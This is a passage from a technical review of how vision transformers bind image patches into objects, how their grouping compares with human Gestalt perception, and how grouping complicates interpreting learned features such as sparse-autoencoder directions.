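The linear probe did clearly worse than the quadratic ones. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the network represents the same-object relation in a quadratic form, like the match score in attention. But a linear probe of this kind would fail even if each patch simply carried a label for its object.

Suppose one unit is at +1 for every patch of the first object and −1 for every patch of the second, so its value identifies a patch's object. Adding the values for two patches gives 2 if both belong to the first object, −2 if both belong to the second, and 0 if they belong to different objects. Because 0 lies between −2 and 2, no single threshold on the sum can separate same-object pairs from different-object pairs. Multiplying the values separates them, giving +1 for every same-object pair and −1 for every different-object pair.

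The quadratic probe's success therefore shows that the readout has to compare the patches, but not that the network represents a relation between them in addition to a label for each patch.

As evidence against labels, Li and colleagues point out that the quadratic probe also outperformed the probe that assigned each patch to a particular object. But that probe used the same directions for every photograph, and the labels might change from one photograph to the next. Suppose the patches of two objects have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one photograph, and (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) in another. In both photographs, the dot product is 1 for patches of the same object and 0 for patches of different objects. A classifier that assigns patches to the nearer of the first two directions would put both objects in the second photograph under (0, 1), so it would do worse than the quadratic probe even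 though each patch's code correctly labeled its object.

Attention is the only step in the network that compares two patches, so Li and colleagues checked whether attention weights follow the same-object scores from the previous layer. They found correlations of 0.163 and 0.201 in the middle layers, or 3 to 4 per cent of the variance. They expected a modest relation because attention has many other uses. The test used a single artificial scene, and patches of one object tend to be similar and close together, either of which could raise attention weights without any binding.

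### Altering the binding information

To test whether the network needs this information, Li and colleagues changed the part of each embedding that the probe reads, at the 18th layer of DINOv2-Large. In one version they shuffled that part among the patches of an image. In another they used the human outlines to move it halfway or all the way to its average over the patch's object. They then retrained simple readouts to divide photographs into regions by category or by individual object. The table gives the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions, and the DINO training loss, where lower is better.

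| | Unchanged | Half shuffled | All shuffled | Half averaged | Fully averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categories | 44.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 | 44.9 | 43.6 |
| Separate objects | 35.1 | 31.4 | 28.2 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| DINO loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 | not measured | not measured |

Shuffling damaged the division into separate objects more than the division into categories, as expected if that part of the embedding helps with binding. It also raised the training loss. But the same part probably holds information about colour, texture and category, which shuffling would also misplace. Shuffling an equally large part that the probe doesn't use would show how much of the damage was specific to binding. The gain from averaging is also hard to interpret, since the outlines gave the readout part of the answer. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding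 and performance on these tasks.

*I Walk the Line* finds that, in artificial displays, attention heads that respond to an outline continuing across patches often contribute to the information a probe later finds about which patches belong to the same object. Good continuation, like similarity, can therefore help bind patches into objects. How much it contributes in photographs, where other cues are available, is not yet known.

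### Identical objects

The similarity law groups two identical cars together, whereas object binding requires keeping their patches apart. Li and colleagues tested this conflict with an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2-Large, the probe increasingly separated the individual objects up to the middle layers. In later layers it merged the cars again, and at the final layer it classified many pairs of patches from the two identical cars as belonging to one object.

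The researchers also placed four identical cars in one image and subtracted the embedding of each patch in the first car from the embedding of the corresponding patch in each of the others. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other cars, which the researchers interpret as a compact code for individual objects. A code for position alone could produce the same clusters, because all the patches in a given car are the same distance and direction from their counterparts in the first. The researchers also prove that a transformer can treat identical patches differently only because of their position. Repeating the subtraction on patches of a blank wall, with the same spacing as the car patches, would show whether the clusters depend on the presence of objects.

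### How binding falls with distance

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, points out that two random patches of one object are usually close together. A same-object probe can therefore score well by linking nearby patches. Singal trained probes on equal numbers of same and different pairs and measured how often they bound two patches of the same object as the distance $d$ between them grew. The results fitted the curve

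$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

The length $\lambda$ sets how quickly binding declines to its floor, $c$. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43, so the part above the floor halves roughly every four patches. For CLIP, the values were 7.6 and 0.42. The table gives the probabilities for DINOv3 on ADE20K, with distance and object size both in patches.

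| Distance | Size 8–16 | Size 16–32 | Size 32–64 | Size 64 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The columns are nearly the same, which suggests that distance matters much more than size. But objects of the same size can have different shapes. A compact object of 16 patches is only 4 patches wide, so the pairs 15 or more patches apart in the column for the smallest objects must come from very thin objects or objects in several pieces.

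Grouping by proximity could explain the decline, but so could at least two other things. Neighbouring patches have similar features anyway, and Singal accepts that this makes some decline almost inevitable. The probe could also have learned the decline from its training pairs. "Same" pairs are typically closer together than "different" pairs, and embeddings carry information about position, so the probe would be more accurate if it predicted "same" less often at long distances when the other evidence was unclear. Training on equal numbers of same and different pairs at every distance would remove this advantage.

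The human law of proximity also depends on relative distance, while the curve here seems to follow absolute distance on the patch grid. Showing the network the same photographs at twice the size would test this. If binding depends on absolute distance, $\lambda$ would stay at 5.5 patches and binding would fall off over half as much of the object, but if it depends on relative distance, $\lambda$ would double to 11 patches.

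Singal's main argument relies on the claim that proximity can't explain the floor of 0.43 for distant patches of the same object. But to interpret that number, we need to know how often the probe binds patches of different objects at the same distance, which Singal doesn't report. If that rate were also 0.43, the probe couldn't tell whether distant patches belong to the same object, whereas a rate of 0.10 would mean it still detects objects across the whole picture. The floor is also slightly below one half, so on average the probe leans towards "different" for distant patches of a single object.

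The preprint's evidence on objects of the same category is stronger. The probes separated patches of two different objects about 12 to 13 percentage points less often when the objects were of the same category. The gap stayed about the same after Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size. A classifier based on cosine similarity, this time with a properly tuned threshold, had gaps of only 4.8 points for DINOv2 and 6.0 for DINOv3. Singal concludes that the probe detects something beyond similarity, although a classifier that separates all pairs poorly will also tend to have a small gap. The confusion between objects of the same category fits the merging of the cars, and both suggest that a same-object probe partly detects what kind of thing each patch shows.

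The probes joined a part, such as a handle, to its parent object as often as they joined two patches within the object. This is less surprising if the training data outlined mugs with their handles, since the probes would then have learned to join the two. Partly hidden objects at first seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones, but the difference almost disappeared after matching for size. Occlusion therefore doesn't weaken binding overall, but this result doesn't show whether the network joins two visible pieces of an object when something hides the middle, as amodal completion requires.

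### The conflict over masked autoencoders

Masked autoencoders look well organised in activation maps but did poorly with the same-object probe. Singal got an even worse result for one, an AUC of 0.54, while CLIP scored 0.85 on the same test. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen same-object pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance. However, masked autoencoders get respectable scores in the studies with dots on photographs. The first row of the table is also an AUC, which measures how well similarity to one patch separates the rest of its object from everything else. The second row is accuracy on the two-dot task, and the third is the accuracy of the quadratic probe.

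| Measure | Masked autoencoder | Original DINO | DINOv2 | Trained to classify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adeli and colleagues (2023), AUC | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.61 (convolutional) |
| Adeli and colleagues (2026), % | 80.7 | 76.5 | 89.0 | 70.6–72.2 |
| Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), % | 76.3 | – | 90.2 | 84.2 |

DINOv2 did better than the masked autoencoder in every comparison. Models trained to classify did worse than the masked autoencoder on the two-dot task but much better than it with the quadratic probe.

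The activation maps can't show whether the network distinguishes individual objects. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* shows that a masked autoencoder separates figure from ground, but it could do that while giving two overlapping deer the same value. The AUC of 0.85 isn't decisive either, because patches of the same object are closer together on average than other pairs of patches, so similarity between neighbours would raise it.

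The 80.7 per cent is harder to dismiss because Adeli and colleagues matched the distances, chose photographs with two overlapping objects, and used equal numbers of same and different pairs. The readout must therefore have used information about the objects or their appearance. It was more flexible than the quadratic probe, but the transformers trained to classify did worse with the same readout.

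The procedure of Li and colleagues, however, may have disadvantaged the masked autoencoder. DINOv2 received each photograph whole, as a grid of 37 by 37 patches. The other models accept only 224 by 224 pixels at a time, so the researchers enlarged the photographs where necessary and cut them into crops. If the crops didn't overlap, only about one in eight random pairs of patches came from the same crop of the masked autoencoder's input. For the remaining pairs, the network processed the two patches separately, so it could not have related them.

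The classifier had the same difficulty, but it could use categories instead. It can recognize two patches as sky even in separate crops, and a photograph usually contains only one sky. A masked autoencoder's training encourages category learning less, so cropping could hurt its performance more. This would explain why the classifier did better here but worse on the two-dot task. Restricting the quadratic probe to pairs within one crop would test this explanation.

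Li and colleagues also report that a simple distance threshold scored 77.2 per cent, slightly more than the probe on the masked autoencoder. They describe it as a threshold on the distance between embeddings, but they may have meant the distance between patches in the image, because they say it captures the statistics of the dataset and give one figure for all layers. If so, the probe on the masked autoencoder did slightly worse than a method that used only how far apart the patches were.

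That makes it likely that something went wrong in the measurement. A masked autoencoder must predict pixels at particular places, so its embeddings must contain position, and position alone should give an AUC well above 0.54. One possible cause is that Singal tested only one layer with one probe. Another is that the Hugging Face version of the model, which Li and colleagues used, hides and reorders patches at random by default. A researcher who left this on would compare embeddings with the outlines of the wrong patches, and the scores would fall close to the baseline.

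Masked autoencoders therefore seem to hold some information about which patches share an object, but less than the recent DINO models do. The claim that they have almost no binding is based on two measurements that may have failed for other reasons. It is still unclear whether they bind better or worse than classifiers. The best test would be to run the quadratic probe on the two-dot pairs, with each photograph processed whole.

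## Agreement between model grouping and human grouping

A network can divide photographs into objects correctly and still not group as people do. If a person and a network each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly, their accuracy is the same whether they failed on the same 20 pictures or on different ones. Failing on the same 20 would suggest that the same things make a picture hard for both.

### Error consistency

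Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed comparing errors image by image. Their measure, error consistency, starts from the share of images on which two observers are either both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$. Accurate observers will often both be right by chance, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected of independent observers, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

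where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies.

If both observers are right on 80 of 100 images, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Suppose they share 12 of their 20 failures. Each then fails alone on 8 images, so they agree on 84, and $\kappa$ = (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. Sharing all 20 failures would give 1, sharing 4 would give 0, and sharing none would give −0.25. According to Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 between equally accurate observers is what one would expect if one copied the other on half the images and answered independently on the rest.

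A $\kappa$ near 0 is good evidence that two observers work differently, but a high $\kappa$ is weaker evidence that they work alike, because different strategies can produce the same answers. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional classifiers made errors similar to each other's but not to people's. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the brain-inspired CORnet-S had a $\kappa$ of 0.71 with an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 0.07 with people, compared with 0.33 between people.

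Klein and colleagues also point out two weaknesses of the measure. It depends partly on accuracy, since observers with different accuracies can't fail on all the same images. It is also noisy. With 400 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide, so they recommend using at least 1,000.

### Forty-five models on four tasks

Athreya and Malladi published the broadest comparison of this kind in August 2026. They took images and human data from earlier studies and gave 45 models four tasks:

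- naming 80 filled black silhouettes, with sixteen categories to choose from
- picking the odd one out of three colours (120 sets)
- counting the differently coloured series of points in a scatterplot (40 plots)
- picking the odd one out of three photographed objects (500 sets)

Fifteen of the models were image encoders, and the researchers used their activations to identify the odd one out, as described for DINOv2. For silhouettes, they compared each image's activations with a typical activation vector for each category, based on 80 other silhouettes. For counting, they trained a simple regression. The other thirty models received the image with a written question and answered in words.

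The table shows the average scores for each family of models. Scores are the percentage of a model's answers that matched the most common human answer, except in the counting column, where they are the percentage that matched the true number.

| Models | Silhouettes | Colours | Counting | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoders trained with labels (6) | 68 | 50 | 49 | 38 |
| Self-supervised encoders (5) | 55 | 59 | 66 | 40 |
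| Image-text encoders (4) | 69 | 55 | 38 | 46 |
| Small open vision-language models (7) | 65 | 36 | 33 | 34 |
| Closed vision-language models (23) | 75 | 54 | 50 | 47 |
| Always naming the same position | – | 35 | – | 39 |

The advantage of image-text training was clearest on objects, where the weakest of the four image-text encoders tied with the best of the other eleven. This is unsurprising, because captions name the things in an image, and people probably judge photographs of objects largely by what the objects are. Self-supervised encoders did best on colours, led by DINOv2.

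Athreya and Malladi also credit image-text training with the most human-like errors on silhouettes, but this depends on one model, CLIP. Its $\kappa$ was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for DINOv2 and 0.22 for EVA02-CLIP, another image-text encoder. BEiT and the masked autoencoder had the lowest values, 0.17 and 0.19, but they named fewer than 40 per cent of the silhouettes correctly. At that accuracy, $\kappa$ with a typical person could not have exceeded about 0.4, so their low values partly reflect how often they failed rather than which images they failed on.

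None of the small open vision-language models beat the position-guessing level on objects. The question format can't be the whole reason, because GPT-5 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model tested, scored 55 per cent on the same questions.

A model's rank on one task was a poor predictor of its rank on another, with rank correlations between tasks ranging from 0.15 to 0.62. BEiT was the best of the 45 models at counting colours (92.5 per cent) and the worst at silhouettes. Some of this inconsistency must be noise, since scores based on 40 scatterplots are uncertain by up to 15 points either way, but noise can't explain a contrast as large as BEiT's.

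### How firm the silhouette results are

On silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the average person, who scored 72 per cent. But the test had only 80 images, and the 95 per cent interval lies entirely above the human average for only about 14 of those models. The comparison also favoured the models, because people saw each silhouette for just a fifth of a second, while the encoders used a readout based on other silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen classifiers without such a readout on the full set of 160 silhouettes and found an average accuracy of 54 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for people.

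The average $\kappa$ between two people was 0.489, and four models reached it: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.59), GPT-5.4 (0.54), GPT-5.5 (0.51) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.49). Athreya and Malladi describe this as parity with people, which seems fair for the group as a whole. But four more models scored between 0.47 and 0.49, and 80 images are far too few to separate them from GPT-5.4 Pro. Even the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human value, and its score is likely to be somewhat too high because it is the highest of 45 noisy estimates.

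Later releases did not always make more human-like errors. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had values between 0.32 and 0.39, lower than that of Opus 4.6, although all three were at least as accurate. Since every model was tested on the same 80 images, a paired comparison could show whether this drop is real.

### Whether a silhouette tests closure

Athreya and Malladi use silhouettes to test closure, but the task seems better described as a test of shape recognition. They argue that a model without texture or interior detail must rely on completing the global shape. However, a filled silhouette has an unbroken outline, so there is nothing to complete. The task also doesn't require the whole shape, since a trunk may be enough to identify an elephant.

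*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports 51 visual tests of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, run between August and November 2024. The models matched or outperformed healthy adults at straightforward recognition, including of silhouettes and outlines. But all three scored below chance on a test of matching partly covered shapes and on another of matching shapes with hidden contours.

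*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) provides more recent evidence. Yuan, Liu and colleagues have since extended its benchmark to models as recent as GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The benchmark includes a standard psychological test of closure, in which the task is to recognise objects in incomplete drawings. The table shows results on the closure test beside accuracy on Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes, in per cent.

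| | Filled silhouettes (August 2026) | Incomplete drawings (2026 version) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 72 | 55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76 | 10 |

The test has only 20 drawings, so the differences between models mean little, but people scored far higher than the models. The best of the 39 models, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, scored 25 per cent. GPT-4o scored 15 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 5, although GPT-5.5's overall score on the benchmark was more than twice GPT-4o's. The difficulty with incomplete drawings does not extend to every test of visual organisation. On the benchmark's test of finding a given shape within a distracting pattern, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent and people scored 57.

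The comparison with silhouettes isn't exact, because the drawings differ in more than their gaps and come without a list of sixteen categories. Such a list may matter a great deal, since GPT-4o came close to human accuracy on Lonnqvist and colleagues' fragmented objects when choosing from twelve categories. Giving the models sixteen options for each incomplete drawing would show how much of the performance gap is due to closure.

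The odd-one-out tasks also test the similarity law only indirectly. Judging that two of three colours are alike doesn't require grouping the elements of a display, and the object task depends mostly on meaning. Counting colour series is a closer test because all the points appear in one image, but a model could still detect which colours are present without grouping the points by colour. There were also no human answers for individual plots, only a published estimate that people can handle between 6 and 12 colours.

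### What text answers show about representations

A model's written answer about an image depends on its language model as well as its image encoder. Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*, asked three Qwen2.5-VL models with nearly identical encoders but language models of different sizes to find a given face in a grid of four pictures. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 25 per cent, which is chance, while the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models scored 65 and 98 per cent. The smallest model's result alone could have suggested that its encoder could not tell faces apart, so poor answers from small open models are weak evidence about what their encoders represent.

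High agreement with people can also be misleading evidence about a model's image encoder. On the colour task, the eight GPT-5 models fall into two groups. GPT-5, its Mini and Nano versions, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 71 to 77 per cent of trials, while GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 agreed on 45 to 49 per cent. On the object task, the same two groups agreed with people on 53 to 56 and 39 to 46 per cent of trials, respectively. A difference in settings, such as how much a model reasons in text before it answers, is a more likely cause than the image encoders, which are unlikely to have become worse for three releases and then recovered.

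If that is right, the better scores may come from naming the colours and reasoning about the names, in which case they would be weak evidence of how the model organises an image. Athreya and Malladi attribute the differences between closed models to their training. Testing one model with its reasoning on and off would help decide between the two explanations. But the activations of closed models are not public, so outside researchers can't check whether a human-like answer reflects human-like grouping inside the model.

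### Inferring rules about groups

*Gestalt Vision* (Sha, Kersting and Dhami) tests whether models can use groups in reasoning. Its benchmark contains over 3,000 tasks on proximity, similarity, closure, symmetry and continuity. Each task has a hidden rule, such as that the shapes must together form a yellow-green triangle. A model sees three images that follow the rule and three that break it, then classifies six new images. The prompt for the vision-language models also names the grouping principle. The vision transformer can't read a prompt, so the researchers trained it separately on the six examples of each task. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

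| Model | Proximity | Similarity | Closure | Symmetry | Continuity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformer | 52 | 52 | 54 | 50 | 54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 49 | 49 | 63 | 57 | 50 |
| InternVL3 2B | 52 | 51 | 60 | 57 | 54 |
| InternVL3 78B | 61 | 61 | 73 | 62 | 65 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 69 | 71 | 77 | 60 | 69 |

GPT-5 did best on every principle except symmetry, but it did not fully solve any category of task. The model dates from August 2025, so its scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

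A wrong answer here could have causes other than a failure to group the shapes. The model might have grouped them but inferred the wrong rule from six examples, or it might not have resolved the individual shapes well enough. The smallest shapes took up 2 per cent of the width of a 224-pixel image, or between 4 and 5 pixels, which is hardly enough to tell a circle from a square.

The result for the vision transformer is especially hard to interpret. When Sha and colleagues gave it 100 examples of each kind instead of three, it labelled nearly every test image as breaking the rule. They conclude that more examples made it rely on cues that don't generalise. But near-constant answers suggest that the training itself failed, and such answers don't show whether the pretrained activations contained the groups. A probe on the frozen activations would test that better.

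Sha and colleagues also withheld the name of the principle on 100 proximity tasks. GPT-5 then fully solved somewhat fewer of them, and the other three vision-language models did about as well as before. Identifying which principle to look for was therefore not the main obstacle, at least for proximity. The models may have failed to apply the principle or to find the rule.

The benchmark's rule-breaking images could be used to distinguish these failures. Some keep the right colours and shapes but scatter them so that the groups disappear, while others keep the groups but change a colour or shape. A model that caught only the changed colours and shapes would probably be failing to group. Sha and colleagues report combined scores, so their results don't show whether any model did this.

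Human scores would also help. In one example with three circles made of small shapes, GPT-5 failed completely when each circle had only a few shapes and succeeded when each had many. People might also find the sparse circles ambiguous, and this failure would then count as agreement with them. A more direct test would be to draw a line around each group before asking the model for the rule. A sharp rise in accuracy would mean the model had been failing to find the groups. If accuracy barely changed, the model probably had trouble working out the rule.

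## What grouping implies for interpreting learned features

A feature here is a single neuron, or a direction in activation space, whose activation tracks some property of the image. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most and giving it a label such as "fur" or "curve". Grouping complicates this because the feature may respond to how parts of the scene belong together, and because the people choosing the label also group what they see.

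### Curves and boundaries in InceptionV1

Some of the most detailed labels come from articles in the online journal Distill about the classifier InceptionV1. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families by hand.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, spent months studying ten neurons in the fifth layer, each of which prefers curves at a particular orientation. They distinguished three things that "this neuron detects curves" could mean: that curves themselves cause the firing, rather than something that accompanies them; that the neuron responds to many kinds of curve; and that it responds to little else. One of the researchers labelled over 800 images without seeing the activations, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of one neuron's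 total activation. The researchers also drew artificial curves, some of which raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. For *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), they used what they had learned about the algorithm to build curve neurons by hand, and these responded much like the natural ones.

A curve detector combines short pieces of edge, but this doesn't by itself show that it groups them by good continuation. A neuron that only adds up pieces at the right places and angles would also respond to a dotted curve without joining the pieces, and its response would weaken a little with each missing piece. The artificial curves varied in orientation, radius and colour, which doesn't distinguish grouping from simple addition.

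The same layer has neurons that detect boundaries between objects. They combine edges and colour contrasts with input from fifteen "high-low frequency detectors" in the previous layer. These detectors fire where fine detail on one side meets a smooth or blurred area on the other. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), 8 of the 20 neurons most strongly connected to them help to detect boundaries. The boundary neurons mostly respond the same way whichever side has the detail. In a photograph with a blurred background, the detailed side is usually the object, so these neurons seem to discard a cue to which side is figure and which is ground.

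One boundary neuron also receives input from detectors of line endings, so it might respond to the illusory edge of an abutting grating, where only line endings mark the boundary. A researcher could test this with a few drawings.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features that are combinations of neurons. An SAE is a small network that approximates an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

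$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) \ge 0.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training typically minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the $f_i$. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and $b$ is zero. The vector (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and it also equals 5 times the third. The penalty is proportional to 7 when the first two features are used and 5 when only the third is used, so the SAE learns to use the third.

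In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to InceptionV1's early layers and found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. The SAEs also split one boundary neuron that preferred fur on one side into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Gorton presents these as examples from a very early report, not as a systematic survey.

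In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger SAE on DINOv2. Its dictionary has 32,000 features, with about eight active for each patch, and it explains over 88 per cent of the variance in the activations. They then ranked the features by their importance to a linear readout that uses DINOv2's activations to segment photographs into labelled regions. All of the top 50 fired along the outlines of objects. Some of the most important features for classifying rabbits, foxes and cats fire everywhere except on the animal, but stop firing when the animal is removed. They call these "Elsewhere" features.

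Both findings suggest some separation of objects from backgrounds, but neither shows which cues produce it. An "Elsewhere" feature could, for instance, depend on recognising rabbit fur and not on convexity or enclosure. None of these SAE studies, including *IRIS* (2026), tests a grouping law. *IRIS* uses SAE features to count orientation-selective units in vision transformers, but orientation is also a property of single edges.

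### When the label comes from one patch

If a feature's activation at a patch depends on how that patch groups with others, a label based on the patch alone will be wrong. Suppose a feature fires on every patch along a dotted curve, including the blank patches between dots. The patches that activate it most would show some dots and some blank background, and someone who saw only those patches might call it a dot detector with unexplained errors. A better label would be "on the path". The blank gaps in the colour map from Li, Wen and colleagues look like an example of this, but the map lacks the controls needed to confirm it.

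There is better evidence that a feature can fire on one part of an image because of something in another part. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a CLIP transformer and traced each activation back to the parts of the image that contributed to it. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the image made it fire, and only when there was also a frowning face. They checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches between where a feature fired and where its cause was were rare in the early layers and most common at layer 22, where they affected about 14 of the 100.

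The 14 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many features depend on grouping. Some of the 14 features may respond to combinations of objects, like the pills and the face, which no grouping law describes. And a feature that fired on a piece of line only when the piece belonged to a longer contour could count as local, because the piece itself would be a large part of the cause. So even if tracing causes repairs the labels of the 14, some of the other 86 may still depend on grouping.

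Tracing causes is an improvement, but it scores each patch without showing how the patches have to be related. If a feature fires only when three dots are in line, the method may give each dot a third of the credit. It could give the same scores for a feature that counts dots. A researcher has to move the dots out of line to tell the two features apart.

Han and colleagues validated their method by inserting patches into a blank image in order of their scores. The activation recovered much faster than when they inserted the patches where the feature was most active. This test is weaker for studying grouping, because each inserted square adds four new edges and several squares may form groups of their own. Removing an object can likewise leave a hole with the object's outline.

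### When the grouping is a relation between patches

SAEs decompose one activation vector at a time. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains them on randomly sampled patch vectors, and Gorton sampled ten positions from each image and shuffled them. The training objective therefore does not reward preserving relations between patches of the same image. If grouping is such a relation, it may not appear in the dictionary.

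Each patch may carry its own label for its object, and the results of the same-object probe do not rule this out. Li, Salehi and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat each patch embedding as the sum of a part that describes the patch and a part that binds it to others. They use the probe to extract the binding part from one patch at a time. The idea comes from work on language models by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that a low-dimensional code links a name such as "Alice" to a fact such as "lives in Shanghai". Editing the code can attach the fact to someone else.

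"Elsewhere" features also support the reply, since they show that an SAE can find a feature of one patch that depends on the contents of other patches. But a code for a particular object might be harder to find than a code for "background of a picture with a rabbit", which means the same thing in every photograph. If object codes used different directions from one photograph to the next, a fixed dictionary might split each code among many features, none with a clear meaning.

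If a network marked objects with a consistent code, an SAE could find that code and a person could still mislabel it. Suppose the network marks the leftmost object in every image with the same direction in activation space. The feature would look like a detector for the left side of the image, and Fel and colleagues did find features that mark the left, right and bottom. Extending the leftmost object across the middle of the image would show whether the feature tracks the object or the position, because only an object feature would extend with it.

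The SAE might also lose the binding code. If the code occupied 10 of the 768 dimensions in Fel and colleagues' model, with average variance in each, it would account for only 1.3 per cent of the total variance. Their SAE leaves up to 12 per cent unexplained, so it could omit the whole code and still score well. Training the same-object probe on the SAE's reconstructions would test this. For a closely related version of DINOv2, the probe scored 87.5 per cent on the original activations, against a baseline of 72.6. A score near 87.5 on the reconstructions would mean that the SAE had kept the information, even if no one could name the features carrying it. Until someone runs this test, the worry about SAEs seems reasonable but unproven.

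### When people supply the grouping

People name a feature by looking for what its top-activating images have in common, and they see those images as organised into objects and groups. If the network organised images in the same way, the common property should be easier to notice and describe. This is a plausible reason to prefer networks that group as people do.

Models that agree with people on one task often disagree with them on another, so there may be no generally human-like network to prefer. A network's features might be easy to name when they concern colour and hard to name when they concern shape. The studies of agreement also didn't ask anyone to name features, so it is untested whether networks that agree more with people have features that are easier to name. To test this directly, volunteers could label the features of two networks that differ in how well they agree with people.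 Other volunteers would then use the labels to predict which of two new images activates a feature more. If the more human-like network has features that are easier to name, its labels should lead to more accurate predictions.

The InceptionV1 articles give some reason to doubt that the similarity is necessary. Researchers did not expect to find high-low frequency detectors, but they could describe them well after testing them with artificial patterns.

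The other difficulty is that the grouping may come from the viewer rather than the network. The grouping laws apply to a colour map of a network's activations as they do to any other picture, so people join patches of similar colour, continue interrupted edges and close gaps. They may therefore see a complete triangle where the map contains only a few scattered patches of roughly the right colour.

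Something similar happened when Nick Cammarata labelled curves by hand. After looking at hundreds, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether some faint curves were real. His team then drew pictures of what had activated the neuron. The pictures showed curves that the labels had missed, and the team concluded that the neuron was better than a person at detecting curves in such cases. They may be right, but this evidence has a similar problem. Each picture shows what would excite the neurons that feed the curve detector, and many of those respond to lines and small curves. The pictures would tend to contain pieces of curve even if the detector had fired by mistake, and a viewer would readily join them up.

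Measuring activations can remove much of this risk. For a Kanizsa figure, a researcher could mark the triangle's interior before looking at any activations, then compare the average activation inside it and just outside it, both when the discs are aligned to suggest a triangle and when they are turned so that they don't. If people have to judge the activation maps, they should not know which figure each map came from.

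### When an intervention changes the output

An intervention can show that the network uses a feature, whereas the feature's resemblance to a grouping law cannot. The main objection is that changing the feature may put the network into a state that never occurred in training, so the output changes for reasons unrelated to grouping. Arnold and Gröbner's experiment, in which they scaled down the BEiT head, has this problem.

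Researchers can reduce the problem by making less drastic changes. For example, when Li, Salehi and colleagues shuffled the binding parts of the embeddings instead of deleting them, every value was one the network had produced for that picture. Even so, a patch of sky might end up with a binding part from a deer, a combination the later layers would rarely have received.

Raising and lowering the feature gives a stronger control than changing it in only one direction. Damage to the network depends mainly on the size of the change, so equal changes up and down should do roughly the same damage. If raising the feature makes the network more likely to treat two fragments as one object, and lowering it makes that less likely, damage is a poor explanation. Other features still need to be changed by the same amount for comparison, because changing almost any feature might happen to push the output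 one way or the other.

### A protocol for one feature

Suppose a researcher suspects that an SAE feature in DINOv2 responds to good continuation, because it fires along outlines in photographs, even where they are interrupted. The model cuts a 224-pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. The following test measures the feature's response at one blank patch while changing only what surrounds it. The response values are invented.

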